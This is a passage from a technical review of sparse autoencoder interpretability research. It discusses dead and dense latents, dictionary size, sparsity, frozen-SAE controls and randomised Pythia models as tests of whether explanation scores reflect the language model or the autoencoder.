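One remedy for dead latents is resampling, which gives them new weights partway through training. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their comparison ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, and these SAEs ended up with few dead latents.

Another is an auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues take the error that the live latents leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and have the dead latents with the highest values (typically 512 of them) produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of it. The training loss becomes

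$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains, this gives dead latents a gradient, which can bring them back into use. It adds only about 10% to the cost of training. With this loss and parallel initial directions, 7% of the latents were dead in Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents. They mention an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

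The auxiliary loss also makes training depend on the threshold for counting a latent as dead. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup counts a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens as dead and so pushes it to fire more. A longer window would change the SAE as well as the number of latents counted as dead.

### What a dead rate says about the subject model

A higher share of dead latents may reflect how the autoencoder was trained rather than how hard a model's vectors are to decompose. With 64 active latents and no auxiliary loss, *Explanations that Transfer* found 5% dead latents for BGE and 29% for Gemini. Adding the auxiliary loss reduced Gemini's rate to 0.4%, a larger change than the original gap between the two models. The dictionaries also differed in size, with 3,072 latents for BGE and 9,216 for Gemini, so even without the auxiliary loss Gemini had more than twice as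 many live latents.

In principle, a high dead rate could still be a sign that a model's activations are very simple and need few latents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. In Dorrell's analysis, an additional latent can't reduce the loss once the error on every data point is below a limit set by the sparsity penalty.

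SAEs trained on language models probably don't reach this point. The same analysis implies that a wide enough dictionary keeps splitting its latents until each direction in the data has its own latent, and a language model's activations point in an enormous number of directions. Gao and colleagues also found that dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse, so those latents could have improved it had they been active. A high share of dead latents in a language model SAE is therefore mainly evidence that training went badly.

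### Live latents under three objectives

Braun and colleagues show how much the number of live latents can vary for a single model. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with three objectives, each combined with a sparsity penalty:

- The local objective is the usual one, which minimises the error in the reconstructed activation.
- The end-to-end objective ignores that error and trains the SAE to preserve the model's output probabilities when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
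- The downstream objective also preserves the output probabilities, but adds a penalty for changing the activations in later layers.

Every dictionary had 46,080 latents. Braun and colleagues compared SAEs that added a similar amount to the model's loss, and then SAEs with a similar L0. These are the numbers of live latents:

| Layer | Objective | Similar added loss | Similar L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
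| 2 | Local | 41,000 | 18,000 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 22,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | Downstream | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| 6 | Local | 26,000 | 21,000 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 22,000 | 25,000 |
| 6 | Downstream | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | Local | 33,000 | 28,000 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | Downstream | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The share of live latents ranges from 33% to 89% across SAEs trained on layer 2 of the same model. How the training methods rank also depends on what the researchers hold equal. In layers 2 and 6, the local SAE has more live latents than the end-to-end SAE when their added loss is similar, but fewer when their L0 is similar.

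Braun and colleagues also treat a low count of live latents as good, arguing that, other things being equal, a better SAE needs fewer of them to account for the model's performance over a whole dataset. Karvonen and colleagues treat unused latents as wasted capacity. Both views make sense for an SAE, but using them to compare two models would give opposite rankings.

Explanation scores don't show which view is right. At similar added loss, the downstream SAE at layer 6 had 11,000 fewer live latents than the local one, but its average simulation score was 0.10 higher. It was sparser, with an L0 of 37 compared with 69, which might explain the better score. When L0 was similar, Braun and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between the two objectives at any of the three layers.

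### Dead neurons belong to the model

Neurons in the language model itself can also be dead, and an SAE can't have caused that. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the open OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their feed-forward layers use ReLU, so an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including code, court documents and mathematics.

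The dead neurons might still fire on rarer inputs. If firings were independent, we could be 95% confident that a neuron silent on 20 million tokens fires less than about once in 7 million. Voita and colleagues argue that whether these neurons never fire or fire only rarely makes little difference to their interpretation, in which early layers have enough neurons to reserve some for specific, simple patterns. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Many live neurons in the early layers detected only a few tokens, usually variants of one word, and the largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

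Larger OPT models generally had more dead neurons, but the model with 350 million parameters had none. It also lacked neurons that respond to only a handful of tokens. This model normalises its activations after each attention and feed-forward block, while the others do so before, and Voita and colleagues suggest that this seemingly minor difference affects how interpretable the neurons are. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't train a second 350M model with the usual placement.

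The dead-neuron rate is therefore a property of the model itself, unlike the dead-latent rate of an SAE, but it is an ambiguous measure of interpretability. A dead neuron needs no description, so a layer in which 70% are dead has far fewer neurons to describe. It also has fewer neurons to represent information, which could make the remaining ones more polysemantic. In OPT, the remaining neurons seem to have become more specific instead. The same ambiguity affects any comparison that scores neurons directly, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer*.

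### Counting dense latents

Sampling is much less of a problem for dense latents. If a latent fires on 10% of tokens, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens would measure its frequency to within about half a percentage point. The choice of threshold matters more. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) usually calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. It reports that the number of latents above 5% and 10% jumps briefly in the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B, but the number above 20% or 30% does not.

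L0 limits the possible number of dense latents, because the firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0. If $n_f$ is the number of latents that fire on more than a share $f$ of tokens, then

$$n_f < \frac{L_0}{f}$$

An SAE with an L0 of 32 can have at most 319 latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. An SAE with an L0 of 320 could have about ten times as many, so comparing the number of dense latents between SAEs means little unless their L0s are similar.

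A very high L0 forces latents to be dense. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 latents and 512 active on each token, so the average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens. These latents were easy to explain with a method that describes token patterns and checks only whether a latent fires, because predicting that a latent fires almost everywhere is often correct. A dense latent can therefore score highly with an uninformative description.

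### Training artefact or real signal

An SAE is supposed to find features that are rarely active, so dense latents look like a failure, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. But some information might be relevant at every token, such as the token's position in its sentence. If the activations carry this information, an accurate reconstruction has to include it.

Sun and colleagues tested these interpretations by retraining. They took an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, as a control, dense latents appeared as before. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

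This result is good evidence that dense latents come from the activations. If SAEs produced dense latents regardless of their input, the new SAE should have had them too. The control matched the number of latents but not the variance removed, so removing other high-variance directions might have had a similar effect. Even then, the cause would be a property of the activations.

The SAE does determine the form the signal takes. Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Dorrell shows why with a simplified SAE that encodes a single number. Latents can't be negative, so if the number varies on both sides of a typical value, the best solution is one latent for values above it and another for values below. If the number stays at its minimum at least half the time, one latent is enough. This fits the observation that dense latents rarely fire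 on more than half of all tokens. Dorrell adds that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative.

An SAE's activation function can change the number of dense latents even when the language model stays the same. Suppose a signal is positive on 8% of tokens, negative on another 8%, and zero otherwise. An ordinary SAE, whose latents can't be negative, represents the signal with two latents, each active on 8% of tokens, so neither is dense at the 10% threshold. An SAE that allows negative values represents it with one latent, which is active on 16% of tokens and therefore dense. If the signal were positive on 20% of tokens and negative on another 20%, allowing negative values would instead reduce the dense count from two to one.

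### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents in Gemma 2 2B into several kinds. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others, near the end of the network, raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens that share a first letter. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R.

Another kind of dense latent lies in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, it changed how spread out the model's predictions were. The effect shrank when they also froze the scaling factor in the model's normalisation step, so the pair probably adjusts the model's confidence. Such a latent has a function, but that function isn't clear from the text on which the latent fires, so it would probably get a poor explanation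 score.

Some latents in the middle layers seem to change meaning from one text to another. In one text, one latent in a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two fired on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one of the two latents while the model continued a text, and a language-model judge decided which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. Explainers usually see passages from many documents, so they would miss this pattern and give a vague explanation.

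These categories cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents also fire together so often that an SAE could learn two mixtures of two real signals, instead of the signals themselves, and reconstruct the activations equally well.

### Whether a dense count can compare models

The number of dense latents is better evidence about the model than the dead rate is. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense latents is stable through the middle layers at every threshold, then rises in the last two layers. The SAEs all come from one series and share a design, so this rise probably reflects a change in the model. Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps in the early layers to chance variation in SAE training, which is a reason to prefer a threshold of 20% or more.

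The number of dense latents is a safer measure than the percentage. Layer 25 has about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or 0.64%. If a dictionary twice as large found the same signals, the percentage would halve even though the model hadn't changed.

Even a fair count of dense latents would not show which model is easier to understand, because a person can understand some dense latents, such as those that track position in a sentence. The count is better evidence of how much of the activation is not sparse, and so of how well an SAE suits the model.

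### Which latents count towards the average

Dead latents also affect comparisons of explanation scores, because they usually drop out of the sample. Suppose 90% of model A's latents are live and score 0.80 on average, while only 50% of model B's are live and score 0.84. B wins if the average includes only live latents. If dead latents count as 0.5, the chance level for detection, A wins:

$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

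$$0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.67$$

The score assigned to dead latents is arbitrary, though. Someone could argue for a score of 1, since "never fires" accurately describes a dead latent, and A would then score 0.82 and B 0.92. A scores higher than B only if dead latents are scored below 0.75.

Excluding dead latents makes more sense for a claim about the subject model, because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction and nobody has to read them. But the live latents may be a biased selection. B's might be the ones for common, simple patterns. If an auxiliary loss revived B's dead latents and they scored 0.72 on average, B's score would fall to 0.78, below A's. Scoring dead latents at chance doesn't solve this either, since it penalises B for a problem with its SAE that better training might fix. The most informative option is to train both SAEs until few latents are dead and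 then score the live ones.

Dead latents can make absorption results misleading. Karvonen and colleagues' first set of ReLU SAEs seemed to have little feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs where the general one should activate. After they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all the designs. They believe the earlier result was due to a high percentage of dead latents.

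Matching latents on firing frequency can cause a different selection problem. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of biological molecules, compared two frequency-matched groups of latents and found no difference in interpretability. Both groups were in a high-frequency range where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. Sampling from a lower range gave more informative results.

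Dense latents are usually too few to change an ordinary average much, but they make up a large share of the latents active on a typical token. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 live latents and an L0 of 32. A hundred of the latents are dense, each firing on 20% of tokens. The dense latents score 0.55 and the rest score 0.80. The average over latents is still about 0.80. But the dense latents account for 20 of the 32 latents active on a typical token, so weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.64.

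## Whether the scores measure the model or the autoencoder

The fourth premise is that the latents belong to the subject model and are not products of the SAE. Researchers can test this by changing the SAE while keeping the subject model fixed. Any change in the score must then come from the SAE or from noise in the scoring.

The noise can be small when scores are averaged over many latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored four published SAEs five times each, with a different random seed each time. With 1,000 latents per run, SAEBench's AutoInterp score had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004. Chanin estimates that two single runs need to differ by about 0.016 to support the conclusion that one SAE scores higher than the other.

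### Dictionary size

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that average simulation scores on Pythia-70M were similar across dictionary sizes, even when the dictionary had fewer latents than the activation had entries. They fixed the weight of the sparsity penalty rather than L0, so L0 may have changed with dictionary size and hidden an effect of size on the scores.

More recent scores rise slightly with the size of the SAE. Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. From the smaller to the larger, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 and the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. In Chanin's scores for Gemma 2 2B, the average AutoInterp score rose from 0.820 with 16,000 latents to 0.839 with 65,000.

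Paulo and colleagues' SAEs differed in sparsity and in how often their latents fired, as well as in size. At layer 24, the smaller SAE had an L0 of 34 and the larger one 55, while at layer 8 the smaller had 51 and the larger 41. About 30% of the larger SAE's latents fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% of the smaller SAE's. Since the pipeline needs well over a hundred activating passages to explain and score a latent, the larger SAE's median score probably leaves out more of its latents.

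One reason scores can rise with dictionary size is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues found three latents in Pythia-70M that fire on apostrophes. One helps predict the "s" in words like "let's", another fires in "I'll" and "we'll", and the third in "don't" and "won't". A smaller dictionary might have had one latent for all of them.

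Splitting latents can raise the average score even if no description improves. Suppose a small SAE has one clear latent that scores 0.9 and one vague latent that scores 0.6, for an average of 0.75. If a larger SAE splits the clear latent into four that each score 0.9 and leaves the vague one unchanged, the average rises to 0.84, even though the subject model and the share of its activity that nobody can describe are the same as before.

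If splitting is common, a single latent should also become worse at detecting a broad concept as the autoencoder grows. Sparse probing tests this by choosing the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as a profession or a language, and measuring how accurately a simple classifier can detect the property from that latent. On SAEBench's five datasets, accuracy in Chanin's runs fell from 0.756 with 16,000 latents to 0.722 with 65,000. But on a newer set of 113 tasks, it was 0.763 for both sizes, so sparse probing provides only weak evidence of splitting.

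These effects are small, but so are the gaps between models. Chanin's AutoInterp score for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.860, a lead of 0.040 over Gemma 2 2B with the smaller dictionary and 0.021 with the larger one. The choice of dictionary size for one model therefore decides about half of the gap. (An SAE on GPT-2 small, a far weaker model, scored 0.868.)

### L0 and feature absorption

A badly chosen L0 can change what the latents mean. If L0 is too low, the SAE may have only one latent to use for two features active on the same token, and it can reconstruct both only if that latent's direction mixes them. If L0 is too high, the SAE can spread one feature over several latents, none of which matches the feature.

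Researchers can measure this on artificial data, where they know the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 true features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents, but only 23.4% with 50. More active latents helped on SynthSAEBench, a larger and more complicated artificial dataset. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between each true feature and a TopK SAE's nearest latent rose there from 0.644 with 20 active latents to 0.825 with 100.

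The best L0 therefore depends on the data, and two language models may need different values, but nobody knows the right value for either. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction error changed smoothly, with no bend to suggest a natural choice of penalty. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

The best indication of how L0 affects explanation scores comes from two of Braun and colleagues' SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, whose simulation scores differed by 0.10. The higher-scoring SAE had a much lower L0, which was probably the cause, because the training objectives made no significant difference at similar L0. The difference is large, since a typical simulation score is about 0.3.

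Low L0 also encourages the feature absorption described earlier, which can have almost no effect on explanation scores. Suppose a latent for animals doesn't activate on "dog" because a separate latent for dogs activates instead. If one random passage in a hundred mentions a dog but no other animal, the description "animals" loses only 0.005 of balanced accuracy on detection. But anyone who relied on the description would conclude from the inactive latent that the model doesn't treat a dog as an animal. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not mean that the information is missing from the activation.

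### Architecture and random seed

The experiments on pipeline choices showed that the design of the SAE accounts for little of the variation in explanation scores, and Chanin's results for similar designs agree. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with three random seeds. The versions differed only in the number of nested dictionaries. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin calculated how much of the variance came from the version of the SAE, the seed, and fluctuations during training.

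Only seven metrics separated the versions more clearly than chance would. Four of them measured reconstruction, two were forms of sparse probing, and one measured how well edits to latents change one fact without changing others. AutoInterp was not among the seven. On several other metrics, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds.

AutoInterp scores hardly respond to small changes in the SAE. This is a serious weakness when choosing between SAEs, but it could be an advantage when comparing models because it leaves one less source of error.

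Larger differences in design do affect reconstruction. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, two modern designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, both had an explained variance of 0.852, while an ordinary ReLU SAE had roughly 0.06 less. BatchTopK chooses the largest latent values across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

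The random seed affects individual latents much more than averages. Across three seeds, the explained variance of Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.001. But according to Chanin, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that training runs of the same SAE with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents.

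This matters for the fourth premise because a latent that appears with one seed but not another is hard to call a unit of the model. It could still reflect something real. If the model has many more features than the SAE has latents, each run may learn a different selection of them or split the same broad feature differently. But the latents from one run are not an inventory of the model's units. An average over the latents can still be informative, just as two random samples of a population can contain different people and have the same average height.

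### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. Then they trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the number of features and the sparsity of the data.

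In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the second version, some features appeared about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

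Explained variance (71%) can be much higher than recovery (7–9%) because recovery counts every feature equally, while explained variance gives more weight to common features. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, so an SAE that found only those could explain around half of the variance. The result from the first version is harder to dismiss, because all features there were equally common and three designs still reconstructed well with the wrong directions.

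The test shows that an SAE can reach a respectable explained variance with latents that aren't the features behind the data. It can't show the same for explanation scores, because artificial activations don't come from text. The test's features were also independent of one another, unlike a real model's. On SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, TopK again came closest to the true features.

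### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test there. They trained SAEs in which one part could learn little or nothing:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction stays at its random starting value.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, every direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
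- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent fires stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

If a score measures what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat all three. The team trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, for layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had an expansion factor of 32, which gave 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

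They measured explanation scores only on layer 12 of Gemma, with 200 live latents per SAE and an L0 of 160. GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from up to 15 of the latent's strongest passages, then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.87 (0.88 in another part of the paper). With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

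The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 comes from a single run and may be noise. Chanin's AutoInterp scores, which came from a somewhat different test, had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs with 200 latents, so a gap of 0.03 between two runs would not be reliable.

On the other scores, the frozen SAEs also came closer to the fully trained one than one might expect. At the same L0, the best frozen versions of the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.79 on explained variance and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for the fully trained version. The fourth score, for causal editing, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer about the language spoken there should remain French. The best frozen version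 scored 0.73 on this test, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't show for certain that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their claim that frozen SAEs match fully trained ones is too strong. The best frozen results came from two different variants, the soft-frozen decoder for explained variance and editing, and the frozen decoder for probing, where the soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66. Across both models and two SAE designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, some of the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

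### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine limit of 0.8 sounds strict, but it leaves a lot of room. A direction $w$ of length 1 can be

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

where $w_0$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is any direction at right angles to it. The share of the squared length that training can choose freely is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the SAE is still almost certain to miss any given feature. They calculate that the chance of a particular direction lying within the limit of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to the feature, but a latent can still reach about 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong alignment.

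Their own results suggest that the free part does much of the work. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with stricter limits, on layer 12 of Gemma:

| Lowest cosine allowed | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
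| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Reducing the free share from 36% to 10% lowers explained variance by 0.09, and removing the last 10% lowers it by another 0.26. Causal editing scores follow the same pattern. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would get 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.562 is only slightly better than that.

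Sparse probing scores don't follow the pattern, staying between 0.64 and 0.67 under every limit. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size is responsible, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

### What the encoder shows

Freezing the decoder has a further problem for explanation scores, because these scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and not on the direction the decoder adds to the reconstruction. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent added another latent's direction, the AutoInterp score stayed at 0.790.

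The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.87 therefore comes from an encoder that was free to learn, so it doesn't show that a random SAE gets a high explanation score. The result is still mildly surprising, because having to work with a partly random decoder could have made the encoder's firing patterns impossible to describe.

Scores fell in the frozen-encoder experiment, which is the better test. They were also lower in two other experiments with random encoders. When Chanin replaced the encoder's weights with random ones and kept L0 the same, AutoInterp fell from 0.790 to 0.694, about what a scorer would get by always answering "no" in the 14-passage version of the test. Paulo and colleagues tried a completely untrained TopK SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Its median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than random explanations and far below the trained SAEs.

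Explanation scores thus depend on what the encoder has learned, much more than on dictionary size. Yet 30% of the latents in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder still scored above 0.7. Their test may have been easier, since the explainer was given only the passages where each latent fired most strongly. Another possible reason is that their SAE could learn a threshold for each latent, while Chanin's used one threshold for all. With a high enough threshold, a latent fires only on the tokens closest to its random direction. If the subject model places tokens with similar meanings close together, those tokens will often share something a person can describe.

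If this explanation is right, the frozen encoder's good scores are evidence about the activations, because the encoder's directions contain no information of their own. A score that ignores what the SAE has learned can therefore still respond to the subject model. (Whether the structure comes from the model's training or from the text is a separate question, which Heap and colleagues' random models address.)

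The same ambiguity affects a conclusion Korznikov and colleagues draw about TopK. On Gemma, frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as the fully trained one, and they take this to suggest that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. But if the metrics can't detect whether an SAE has found the right features, similar scores can't show that the trained SAE failed to find them.

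### Whether the ranking of two models survives

As with pipeline choices, a comparison depends on whether the gap between two models persists when the SAE settings change. Suppose model A scores 0.90 with a fully trained SAE and 0.88 with a soft-frozen one, while model B scores 0.80 and 0.78. The scores change little with how much the SAE learned, but A leads by 0.10 either way. If B had instead scored 0.92 with the soft-frozen SAE, the order of the models would depend on the SAE. Results from one model can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to vary the SAE settings for at least two.

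Korznikov and colleagues did not set out to rank models, but their results allow a small test of this kind. The SAEs on Gemma and Llama had the same expansion factor, L0 and training text, and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma is about as deep as layer 16 of 32 in Llama. These are the scores with BatchTopK, using starting directions drawn uniformly at random:

| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama | Sparse probing, Gemma | Sparse probing, Llama |
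|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.721 | 0.766 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.699 | 0.659 | 0.752 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.268 | 0.669 | 0.709 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.424 | 0.638 | 0.713 |

With every SAE other than JumpReLU, Gemma leads on explained variance and Llama leads on sparse probing. With JumpReLU, the order is the same in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is probing with a frozen decoder, where Gemma leads by 0.702 to 0.685. So the scores depend on something about the model, even when half of the SAE is random.

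The models' scores may differ for reasons other than interpretability. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries and Gemma's have 2,304. A fixed number of latents covers less of a wider space, which could explain why Llama falls further behind when the decoder is frozen. Llama's dictionary is also larger, which gives sparse probing more latents to choose from. The probing gap for the fully trained SAEs, 0.045, is close to the standard deviation between seeds, so it may be partly noise.

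The choice of layer matters more than the choice between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. At layer 19, Gemma's fully trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.806 on sparse probing, above Llama's 0.766. On causal editing, Gemma scores above Llama's 0.533 at layer 12 (0.720) and below it at layer 19 (0.512).

In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, changing the SAE design reversed the order of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B on simulation, an explanation score. This was a single reversal, and the score also varied greatly with the choice of passages, so the result shows that the order can change but not how often it does.

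Paulo and colleagues' scores contain another reversal, between SAE latents and neurons. With SAEs, Llama 3.1 8B leads Gemma 2 9B on both fuzzing and detection. When they instead scored neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token, Gemma led by 0.62 to 0.55 on fuzzing and by 0.59 to 0.53 on detection. The Llama SAE may have been better than the Gemma one, since it had twice as many latents. Llama's features may also be just as clear as Gemma's but line up less well with single neurons, in which case both rankings are correct and reflect different properties of the models.

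## Untrained and randomised models as a control

Some latents were easy to describe even when the SAE's encoder was random, so the activations themselves probably contain describable structure. The fifth premise is that the subject model learned this structure in training. Scoring an untrained model tests that premise directly. If its latents score as well as a trained model's, a high score is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

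Heap and colleagues ran this test on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Five versions of each model

Before its first layer, a language model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of every model:

- The trained version is the ordinary model.
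- The step-0 version has the model's original starting weights, from before any training.
- The fully re-randomised version has new random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as in the trained matrix.
- The partly re-randomised version keeps the trained embeddings and output weights, and redraws everything else.
- The control keeps all the trained weights but replaces the embedding with fresh random noise every time a token appears.

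In the first four versions, the token "papers" always enters the model as the same vector. In the control it enters as a different vector each time, so no part of the model can detect it. Heap and colleagues therefore expected the control's explanation scores to be at chance.

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents, using 100 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 random latents per SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. The scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

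### Scores by model size and layer

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlap across layers, while the control stays near 0.5. Detection scores follow a similar pattern.

The scores distinguish trained from randomised models better when the models are small. The randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap to the trained version narrowed as the models got larger. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In models with up to 410 million parameters, scores fell in later layers whether or not the model was trained, but Pythia-1B showed no overall decline.

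Overlapping scores don't rule out a small difference. Scores for the trained Pythia-6.9B latents that Heap and colleagues list individually have a standard deviation of about 0.11. An average over 100 latents then has a standard error of about 0.011, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.016. A real gap of 0.03 at a single layer could easily go unnoticed, and that is not much smaller than the 0.05 gap in median fuzzing score between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

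The reconstruction scores follow the same pattern, with explained variance and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction often far lower for the control than for the other four versions. The control's reconstruction error also tended to grow with depth, while the others' shrank. Among the randomised versions, step 0 differed most from the trained model, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the scale of the weights, and the re-randomised versions keep the trained scale.

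Loss recovered isn't meaningful for a randomised model, because such a model can't predict text. Giving equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens produces a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. Suppose a randomised model has a normal loss of 10.90, and a loss of 10.82 when zeros replace its activations. Worse predictions then get a higher score, because an SAE that lowers the loss to 10.88 scores 75% and one that raises it to 10.92 scores 125%.

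Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results for the two models they tried. On Pythia-1B, they tested SAEs with an expansion factor of only 2 and four active latents. Explained variance was clearly worse, but explanation scores were about the same as before for both trained and randomised models.

### Latents that detect single tokens

Latents in randomised models mostly fire on individual tokens. In the fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent in layer 24 fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.96. In the partly re-randomised version, one in layer 28 fires on the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.

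Token entropy, mentioned earlier as a measure of how varied a latent's tokens are, makes this pattern measurable. Heap and colleagues take the examples that activate a latent most strongly, add up its activation on each distinct token, and compute the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. The published values seem to be on a smaller scale, since even latents that fire on a great variety of tokens get only about 0.5.

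In the trained models, entropy rises with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it is generally lower and does not rise in this way. The control has consistently high entropy.

For each version of Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues give the scores of two randomly sampled latents from each of eight layers. Averaging these gives the following:

| Version | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
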